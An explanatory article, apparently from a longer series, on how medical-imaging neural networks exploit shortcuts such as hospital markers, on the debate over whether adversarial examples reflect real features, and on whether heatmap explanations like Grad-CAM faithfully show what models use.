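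Another network misidentified the hospital for only 14 of 30,450 X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place next to the patient to show left and right. Covering the marker would have done little to hide the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it with at least 95 per cent certainty.

Building a model for a single hospital does not remove the danger either. A network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use where an X-ray was taken to help predict the disease. The researchers had to go through the images by hand to find out how the network could tell them apart. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored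 the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed.

### COVID-19 and the markers in the corner

In 2020, many teams trying to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. This is an extreme version of the two-hospital example above, with disease rates of 100 per cent at one hospital and zero at the other. A model that recognised only the source would get a perfect AUC of 1.

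DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays to see what they had learned. Other researchers had gathered the 408 positive X-rays from scientific articles and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. The models did very well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first set, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

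The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so complexity did not cause it. The drop also remained when the team counted as positive only the X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal.

They then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray image. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell almost 300-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

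DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both places, such as the patient's sex or position. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half these shortcuts explain. The final version of the study, published in 2021, covered hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek says that changing the network's design made little difference, but collecting better data made a large one.

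A shortcut can work at every hospital and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest, so a tube is a good sign of a collapsed lung wherever they do this. But Zech and colleagues warn that a model that looked for tubes could miss emergency patients who haven't been treated yet. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar fault outside imaging. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, took doctors' orders for antibiotics as one of its inputs, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. In one hospital system's test, the program missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis.

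### Larger models still do it

Larger models have not removed the problem. Developers train a foundation model once, on a very large collection of images, and then adapt it to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in the shared model can carry over to those tasks.

*RoentMod* tested existing models, including foundation models, with an image generator that adds signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray. A model that recognised each disease by its own signs should raise its score only for the added disease. The models also raised their scores for other diseases, perhaps because they had learned which diseases tend to occur together. Relying on this pattern would help with the average patient but mislead when a patient has only one of the diseases.

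Some increase is reasonable, since fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia to a radiologist too. The generator may also have changed more than the researchers intended. The researchers trained a new model on edited images, but this did not fully stop added fluid from raising the typical pneumonia score.

### Pain, beer and the same knees

In all these cases, researchers had a good idea of what the model should have been using. A network that finds something new is harder to judge. Two teams trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project on people aged 45 to 79 who had worn knee joints or were at high risk of developing them. One team appears to have made a discovery, and the other deliberately produced an artefact.

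In 2021, the first team studied why Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Doctors grade these X-rays from 0 to 4, on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. The team trained a network to predict patients' reports of pain instead of the grade, and tested it on 1,295 new patients. The network's score accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the grade.

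The average Black patient's pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same grade, this gap was only 9 per cent smaller, but among patients with the same network score it was 43 per cent smaller. Much of the extra pain therefore seemed to come from something in the knee that the grade misses, rather than from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used more than 25,000 X-rays from the same project and the same kind of network, a fairly simple one called ResNet-18. They trained it to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which nobody should be able to tell from a knee. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that the researchers called this a "parlour trick".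 They attributed the scores to shortcuts and ruled out both chance and a real link between knees and beer.

Accuracy alone does not show which of these two results is the better discovery. The pain network's 16 per cent corresponds, very roughly, to an AUC of 0.69 for identifying knees in severe pain, which is lower than the AUC for beer.

The X-rays contained many possible shortcuts. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network could identify which of the project's clinical centres an X-ray came from with over 95 per cent accuracy, and that patients and their outcomes differed between centres. Drinking and eating habits may well differ between centres too. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When Hill and colleagues tried to remove such clues, the network learned to use others, and Dartmouth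 Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts as "only marginally successful".

Nobody fully knows what the beer network used. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes the researchers' caution that a network's ability to learn a clue does not prove it used that clue for another task. Some of the score might come from the patient's sex or build, which probably show in a knee. The case for an artefact is that there are many such explanations and no plausible way for beans to affect the joint. But implausibility alone is weak evidence, because a few years ago most eye doctors would presumably have seen no plausible link between sex and the retina.

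The pain result faced the same easy explanations, and its makers tested them.

- **The clinical centre.** They trained the network on four centres and tested it on the fifth, and did this for each of the five. It still accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in pain on average, against 10 per cent for the grade. A network that relied mainly on recognising its training centres should have done much worse.
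- **Other facts about the patient.** They adjusted for the centre, the time of the X-ray, age, sex, weight, smoking, drinking and several other factors. The relationship between the network's score and pain kept about four-fifths of its strength.
- **Signs that radiologists already record.** Adjusting for 19 of these did not weaken the relationship at all, so the network was not just giving familiar signs new weights.
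- **Later pain.** Among patients who started with the same level of pain, a score one standard deviation worse meant 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. A worse score also predicted a worsening of the standard grade.

The last check is especially persuasive because it concerns something other than the label the network had learned to predict. The make of an X-ray machine could predict which knees will get worse only if patients X-rayed on some machines decline faster than those X-rayed on others. The first two checks make that an unlikely explanation.

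Race is a more difficult problem because networks can recognise it from X-rays, and one that did so could appear to explain a racial gap in pain simply by giving Black patients worse scores. That cannot fully explain the result here, because the score predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone and among the other patients alone. The team also trained a network without any Black patients, so that it had little opportunity to learn race as a cue to pain. That network narrowed the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups.

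The team sees this difference as evidence that diverse training data is valuable. The diverse data may instead have let the networks use race as a cue. In that case the lower figure, about a fifth of the gap, is the safer estimate.

The pain result is therefore a limited discovery. The knee very probably contains something related to pain that the grade misses, but the team could not say what it is. All five centres also belonged to one project, so a test at an unrelated hospital would be harder to pass. Comparing the same person's two knees would also help, because a single X-ray shows both, so the machine, day and patient are the same.

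Hill and colleagues argue that a discovery made with an opaque network needs "far greater proof" than a correlation. Most of the proof in the pain study consists of failed attempts to explain the result in other ways, while the beer result has only its accuracy to support it.

### Testosterone or sex?

A prediction can also rest on a real property of the patient other than the one it is supposed to measure. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained networks on 12,000 retinal photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar. Apart from age and sex, their best result was for testosterone, where the network accounted for 54 per cent of the variation between people. Men have much more testosterone than women, so the network could have made its estimates largely by detecting sex. The result therefore doesn't show that a photograph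 could replace a blood test.

The researchers had already found that the photographs revealed sex with an AUC of 0.97, so they trained new networks on women only and on men only. These networks accounted for 3 and 4 per cent of the variation in testosterone. A network trained on a random half of the whole group still accounted for 48 per cent, so the smaller amount of training data did not explain the low figures. The original network was in effect identifying each person's sex and predicting a typical testosterone level for that sex. A simple formula that used only age and sex predicted testosterone better than the network did.

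| Share of variation explained | Women only | Men only | Random half of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testosterone | 3% | 4% | 48% |
| Relative fat mass | 23% | 7% | 40% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 44% | 19% | 29% |
| Age | 89% | 86% | 86% |

The table shows that networks can rely on a proxy to different degrees. The network that predicted age did not depend on sex at all. The one that predicted body fat depended on it heavily, but its predictions still carried some information beyond sex, at least for women.

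Sex is a proxy for testosterone. Unlike the hospital markers, it has a biological link to what the model predicts, and that link holds in every country, so the model would probably pass a test at another hospital. But a doctor who orders a testosterone test already knows the patient's sex and wants to find out whether his level is low for a man, which the network's prediction doesn't show. Whether a proxy is good enough depends on what the user already knows and what she has to decide.

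The check worked because Gerrits and colleagues divided people by sex. They also divided them into four age groups, and the testosterone network still accounted for between 45 and 61 per cent of the variation within each group. A team that had checked only for age would have concluded that the network could detect testosterone.

### When nobody knows the right cue

Radiologists know that pneumonia is in the lungs, so a pneumonia model that reacts to a metal marker is obviously at fault. DeGrave and colleagues could likewise treat the edges of the picture and the shape of the diaphragm as suspicious, because radiologists do not normally use them to look for COVID-19. When no expert can do the task, experts have no such knowledge to check the model against. If a network judges a patient's sex by an odd patch of the retina, the patch could be a camera artefact or a sign that ophthalmologists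 have overlooked.

*Mask of Truth*, which tested networks on medical images with parts hidden, warns that a network may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there.

When a model predicts something experts can't see in the image, they also can't catch its errors one by one. A radiologist can see when a pneumonia model flags clear lungs, and if several come from the same ward, she will start to suspect that the model is relying on something about the ward. Without that check, a model that relies on the wrong thing may be in use for years before anyone notices.

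Surprising results are also more likely to be artefacts. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers train networks to predict 100 things that no expert can see in an image, and that only 10 of them leave any trace there. If the networks detect 9 of those 10, and shortcuts produce equally good scores for 20 of the other 90, then 20 of the 29 apparent discoveries are false. The proportion of false discoveries would be far lower for diseases that doctors can already see, because nearly all of them leave a trace.

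Accurate labels, such as those from records or later diagnoses, do not prevent shortcuts. The beer drinkers had presumably answered honestly.

Experts still know many of the wrong cues, even when they don't know the right one. They can check whether a model relies on the hospital, the scanner, the date, the patient's age and sex, or signs of treatment, as the pain researchers did for most of these. Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging do not test for shortcuts or report on them, so even these checks would be an improvement. But they only cover cues that somebody has thought of, and nobody at Mount Sinai had thought of the reversed colours.

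REDMOD, the Mayo Clinic's model for early pancreatic cancer, avoids some of these problems by measuring only the inside of the pancreas. Lettering in the corner of a scan cannot affect its predictions. But a scanner's settings can change the texture of the whole image, including the pancreas. If the scans of patients who later developed cancer tended to come from different scanners than the other scans, some of the 40 texture measurements could reflect the scanner. A radiologist could not spot this by looking, because nobody yet knows what texture such an early cancer should have.

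## Are the patterns that people cannot see real properties of the world?

A pattern that nobody can see in a scan might come from the patient, from the scanner, or from a quirk of the network that corresponds to nothing in the world. Computer scientists have argued about this for over a decade, mostly using everyday photographs, because networks make a strange kind of mistake.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer, usually by changes too small for people to notice. In a well-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after an invisible change to the pixels. The attacker uses much the same calculation as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the network's weights. The attacker works out how each pixel affects the score for "gibbon" and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction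 that raises it. Repeating this ten to a hundred times is usually enough.

Networks that read medical images are just as vulnerable. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) attacked networks trained for five medical tasks, including finding pneumonia on X-rays. Changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255 reduced accuracy to practically zero.

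An image that fools one network often fools others into the same wrong answer, even when they have different designs and were trained on different images. This is evidence against one early explanation, that networks had memorised random noise in their training images, because noise memorised by one network should not affect the others.

### Useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explained this by arguing that the networks have all learned the same real patterns, which the attacker manipulates. Their definitions use two classes of image, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have average zero and variance one. E stands for the average over all images.

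usefulness = E[*y* × *f*(*x*)]

robust usefulness = E[lowest possible value of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ)]

Usefulness is positive if the feature tends to be high in one class and low in the other. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature ρ-useful if its usefulness is at least ρ, where ρ is above zero. In the second formula, δ is a change to the image, and the attacker picks the most damaging one from an allowed set, such as all changes of up to one shade per pixel. A feature is γ-robustly useful if the second average is still at least γ, also above zero, which means the feature still indicates the correct class on average after the most damaging allowed change. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

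Suppose a region of 10,000 pixels in a retinal photograph is on average half a shade brighter than a midpoint in men and half a shade darker in women. If random variation shifts the region's average by only about a tenth of a shade, the feature's usefulness is 0.98 out of a possible 1, and it identifies sex almost perfectly. But an attacker can darken every pixel by one shade in the men's photographs and brighten every pixel by one shade in the women's, so the robust usefulness is −0.98. If the difference had been 20 shades each way, the same attack would have lowered the figure only from 1 to 0.95. The two differences would be equally real properties of the eye, but people could see only the larger one.

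Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so a network will use fragile patterns as readily as sturdy ones.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, frogs and trucks.

1. They trained a network in the normal way on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They gave every training photograph a target category, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each category on to the next. Under the rule, the target for every dog was "frog".
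3. They altered each photograph slightly so that the network put it in the target category. The largest change they allowed, spread evenly, comes to about 2 levels out of 255 for each colour value.
4. They labelled the altered photograph with the target category. A person would see an ordinary dog with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on nothing but these photographs and labels.
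6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They repeated all this with a second collection, of animal photographs in nine groups.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels moved by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

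The new network had learned from photographs that looked mislabelled, yet on CIFAR-10 it recognised ordinary dogs and trucks far more often than the 10 per cent that guessing would get right. The animal results are harder to judge because the collection has more kinds of dog than of all other animals together.

The fixed rule is the stricter test. Every photograph in that training set that looked like a dog was labelled "frog", so a network that had learned what dogs look like would call ordinary dogs frogs. The new network made this kind of error on 16.2 per cent of the test photographs and labelled 43.7 per cent correctly. As a control, the team altered the photographs using a network trained to resist attacks, which relies much less on fragile patterns. A new network trained on those images made the error 65.5 per cent of the time and was correct only 5.8 per cent of the time.

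So networks can learn patterns that people cannot see and that help to classify new images. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. That seems too strong, because in the retina example, "this region is one shade brighter" is a faithful explanation that anyone can understand, even though nobody could see the difference.

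### Objections and replies

In a comment on the experiment published in *Distill*, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had also slightly strengthened some robust, visible patterns. He trained a simple classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. With the random labels, it got 23.5 per cent of ordinary photographs right, so part of the experiment's 63.3 per cent probably comes from visible patterns. With the fixed rule, it got 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The experiment's 43.7 per cent under the fixed rule is therefore the figure to rely on.

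In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also described a flaw in the definitions. A mixture of a sturdy, useful pattern and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is sturdy. The experiment with the fixed rule makes this an unlikely explanation of the results. An attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part. The new network would therefore learn to connect the sturdy part with the wrong label, and would then fail on ordinary photographs.

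Another commenter, Eric Wallace, argued that the second network was just copying the first, which had learned from correct labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that features pass from one network to the other, but replied that copying a useless quirk would not help a network classify new photographs. This answers the objection, although the second network's knowledge of dogs and frogs still came originally from correct labels, by way of the altered pixels.

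The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran built adversarial examples that pushed one network towards the wrong answer and ten others towards the right one. They fooled the intended network 99.3 per cent of the time but a freshly trained one only 1.7 per cent of the time, whereas standard adversarial examples fooled the freshly trained network 82.5 per cent of the time. He then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on his examples classified 2.8 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 33.2 per cent for one trained on standard examples. His examples evidently exploited faults in one network and contained almost no information about the categories.

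Nakkiran also showed how such a fault can arise. He made images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight random noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. The two kinds of image were easy to tell apart, and a network trained on them was robust after a single pass through the training images. But once it had trained until it memorised even the wrong labels, changing almost any test image by about half a per cent of the distance from black to white was enough to flip its answer. Medical labels are often wrong too, so this could easily happen in a hospital's model.

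Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from real patterns, only that fixing faults in the networks would not get rid of them all. Both sides therefore accept that some adversarial examples come from real patterns and others from faults. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs". Fooling a model with an invisible change does not show whether the model uses a real pattern. Whether the same change fools other networks is better evidence, because Nakkiran's examples, which did not fool other networks, also taught a new network almost nothing.

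### Useful for what?

All these networks learned by matching images to labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether fragile patterns are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They made one set of images that kept mainly the sturdy patterns and another that kept mainly the fragile ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by filling in hidden parts of a picture, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and by removing noise. They tested how well a simple classifier could sort images using what each network had learned, and divided its score by the score it got when the network had trained on the original images.

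On CIFAR-10, all four methods kept at least 79 per cent of their score with the sturdy patterns, but the lowest share with the fragile ones was 31 per cent. On a collection with 200 categories, the method that used labels kept 65 per cent of its score with the fragile patterns, while the one that matched altered copies kept only 7 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile patterns are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training than real features.

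This depends on their definition, which counts a feature as truly useful only if every method can use it. The slight brightness difference in the retina example would be a real difference between men and women, but it might barely help a network fill in a missing piece of retina. Their result does show that fragile patterns have much narrower uses than the shapes and colours people recognise.

Mouton and colleagues repeated the Ilyas experiment on their five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on altered images with random labels were right 81.6 per cent of the time on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50 per cent. On microscope images of tissue, they were right 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Goh's objection to random labels applies here too, so visible patterns may account for some of this accuracy.

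They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist attacks, first on normal test images and then on images degraded by blur, noise, compression or changes in contrast.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue under a microscope | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue under a microscope | To resist attacks | 76.1% | 45.8% |
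| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | To resist attacks | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The fragile patterns seem to have improved accuracy while the images stayed the same and reduced it once the images changed. On the pneumonia X-rays, however, the attack-resistant network did not do best on degraded images. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and artificial blur is a poor substitute for another hospital's scanner. Even so, the results suggest that a hospital could lose much of a model's advantage through a change that no doctor would notice or think important.

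### Artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, thinks the debate has overlooked the possibility that a predictive pattern is an artefact, a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. Such a pattern would be neither random noise nor a property of the thing in the picture.

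A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn does not change. A listener who had never heard of this Doppler effect would wrongly conclude that the horn was playing a lower note. Weather forecasters, who understand the effect, use it to measure speed.

Buckner's other main example is closer to what networks do. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a recording of a heart's electrical activity, it could help a doctor time the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage would be dangerous. An artefact like this can therefore be good evidence for one purpose and bad for another, and people need to know its origin to tell which purposes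 it suits.

Some recent work suggests that at least part of what fools networks is of this kind. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network stores more features than it has room to keep apart, so the features overlap. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features at once, and the small overlaps add up to a large false signal for "gibbon". In small artificial networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 numbers, more overlap generally made the networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, they could show only that this training reduced overlap, and only indirectly. They say there is still no widely accepted explanation of adversarial examples.

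In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connected this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave similar small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the weak ones. This is not very surprising, because he had made the weak features 30 times fainter than the strong ones.

The interaction between model and image also matters in unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an attack-resistant one on 50,000 photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10 per cent of them, and only the resistant one was right on 4.3 per cent. When the team removed the fine detail from the photographs that only the resistant network had got right, the ordinary network got 31.8 per cent of them right. Some of this improvement could be luck, because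 the team had selected photographs that the ordinary network got wrong, so its score could only rise.

In their next, more convincing test, they moved the fine detail from these photographs onto others that the network had classified correctly. The network then gave the same wrong answer only 0.17 per cent of the time, so the detail misled the network only in combination with the rest of the original photograph. Cropping 2 per cent off the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group and added roughly as many new ones. The errors seem to come from how the network and the images interact, as Buckner's account predicts.

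Buckner does not think every invisible pattern is an artefact. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that people miss. The line between visible and invisible patterns also isn't sharp. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed, much better than chance, which label a computer would choose.

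To tell artefacts from real patterns, Buckner suggests an approach that sociologists use when none of their methods is fully reliable. They ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if they keep getting it. The study by Li and colleagues was in effect such a test, and the fragile patterns mostly failed it. But some artefacts could pass it too. Networks of every design could learn to recognise the metal markers in Mount Sinai's X-rays, because the markers really are in the images. To expose that kind of artefact, researchers have to vary the hospital and the scanner as well as the network.

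### Predictive, causal, stable, visible

A pattern can help to predict a disease without being caused by it. The metal markers were real objects and helped to predict pneumonia, but pneumonia does not produce them. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model therefore needs to ask more than whether the pattern it uses is real.

A causal pattern can still be unstable. If an early tumour made the surrounding tissue one shade brighter, the brightness would be a real sign of cancer, but a new scanner setting could erase it. The texture measurements in REDMOD, the Mayo Clinic's pancreas model, could be unstable in the same way. Rescanning the same patients with different settings would help to show whether they are.

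A pattern can also be stable when people cannot see it. For example, networks could still detect signs of race in heavily blurred chest X-rays. Part of that pattern comes from how staff took the X-rays, so a stable pattern is not necessarily a property of the body. To find out what produces a pattern, researchers have to compare patients who differ in the disease but not in the scanner, the ward or the way the picture was taken. They need to do this for visible patterns too, because those can also come from outside the body, as the metal markers that staff place in X-ray images do.

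## Do heatmaps and stated reasons show what the model used?

Comparing patients across scanners and wards can take months, which is too long for a doctor who has minutes to review a flagged scan. Developers therefore often supply an explanation with the prediction. For an image classifier, this is usually a heatmap of the most influential areas. General-purpose models that accept both images and text can write out their reasons instead.

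An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to an expert, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful heatmap as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. A heatmap can easily have either property without the other.

### How a heatmap is computed

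The simplest kind is a gradient map. It uses the same calculation as an adversarial attack to work out how a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score *S* for one diagnosis:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image and *E*(*x*) is a grid of the same size, in which the pixels with the largest values appear brightest.

These numbers measure how the score would change if the image changed slightly, which may differ from what produced the score. Suppose a model adds up the white shading in a lung but stops once the score reaches its maximum. In a patient with severe pneumonia, slightly more or less shading doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero in the region that produced the diagnosis. A method called integrated gradients tries to correct this. It gradually turns a blank image into the real one, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by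 how much the pixel changed.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. By that layer, the image has become a stack of small grids, or feature maps. Each one records how strongly a particular learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

1. Calculate how a small change in each cell of each feature map would alter the score for the chosen diagnosis.
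2. Average these numbers over each feature map, which gives the map a single weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

In symbols, where *A*ᵏ is the *k*-th feature map and *Z* is its number of cells:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) × the sum of ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏ over all cells

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

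In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

### Where, but not what

The addition in the third step discards information about which pattern the network found. Suppose one network has a feature map for coarse texture, with a weight of 2 and a value of 3 over the pancreas. Another has a feature map for brightness, with a weight of 3 and a value of 2 there. Both heatmaps show a 6 over the pancreas, even though the first network may have found a real change in the tissue and the second may be reacting to the scanner's settings.

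Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their method, Grad-CAM. Its coarse map easily locates the cat in a photograph but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore multiplied it by a much finer map from an older method, Guided Backpropagation, which alters the gradient calculation by discarding negative values at each layer. The combined map, Guided Grad-CAM, showed the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

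Heatmaps are also less informative when a pattern spans the whole image, such as a difference in overall brightness. In the race-recognition experiments, models could still predict race after researchers covered the areas marked on the heatmaps.

### Maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the last, and redrew the heatmaps at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change drastically. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but the sharper maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did.

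In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so the labels no longer had any connection with the images, and trained networks to memorise more than 95 per cent of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the pictures. If a heatmap looks much the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

These maps looked convincing because they traced outlines. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training, produced very similar pictures. Integrated gradients had a subtler fault. Randomising the model's weights scrambled which pixels counted for or against the answer, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself, so someone judging by eye could have accepted the map as an explanation.

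Researchers dispute the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) modified the test to remove confounding factors and found that Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients on specially designed tasks. The warning about judging maps by eye does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

Grad-CAM maps passed the test in *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases. They faded to an almost even field when the researchers randomised the network's last layers. This shows that the maps depend on what the network has learned, but not that they mark the right places.

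### Comparing the maps with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021; final version 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues checked whether heatmaps from seven methods mark the disease for ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the answer key, and three others outlined it independently to show how well people could do.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven heatmap methods, but its overlap with the answer key was on average 26.6 per cent worse than the comparison radiologists'. Its hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest point fell inside the outline, was 29.4 per cent worse. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2 per cent worse. Its overlap was 56.1 per cent better than the radiologists' on consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

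Saporta and colleagues made this comparison only on X-rays where the model had correctly detected the finding, so a poor map can accompany a correct answer. For tubes and other support devices, the model's AUC was 0.969, but the brightest point of the map was on the device only 35.7 per cent of the time. Geometry probably explains some of these misses. If a tube is a third as wide as a cell in the map's grid, and the map lights up exactly the right cells, only about a third of the lit area can be tube, and a random point in that area will miss the tube two times out of three.

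The heatmap may misrepresent what the model used, which would explain the remaining error, or it may correctly show that the model recognised the device by something else, such as signs of a bedside X-ray. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the heatmap method is at fault. Radiologists' outlines cannot settle this, because they show where the disease is, not what the model used.

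### Changing the image to test the map

A deletion test can check a heatmap without radiologists. Researchers remove pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and record how fast the model's score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall much faster than when they remove pixels at random.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) ran this test on photographs of hands. The network's average score during deletion was 0.081 with Grad-CAM and 0.211 with random deletion, so the Grad-CAM maps did mark something the network used. A newer method, Grad-CAM++, drew tighter maps around the fingers, but its score of 0.110 showed that they were less faithful, because the network was using the whole hand.

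On chest X-rays, the result was less favourable. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test that starts with almost none of the image and restores the rest in the order given by the map. Higher scores are better. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random order, although its maps had looked focused and easy to interpret. The researchers recommend caution with this measure.

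Tests that cover up parts of an image can mislead too. An X-ray with black squares is unlike anything in the training set, so the model's score may change because of the squares rather than what they hide. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes earlier work showing that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort the results. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with the effects of covering up patches of 2,510 photographs, the correlation was weak, at 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220.

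How far a heatmap can be trusted also depends on the type of model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps by comparing them with boxes in the wrong place, comparing them with radiologists' outlines, and covering 256 patches of each image one at a time. Classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three tests, but every general medical model that combined images and text failed at least one.

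### When experts choose the explanation

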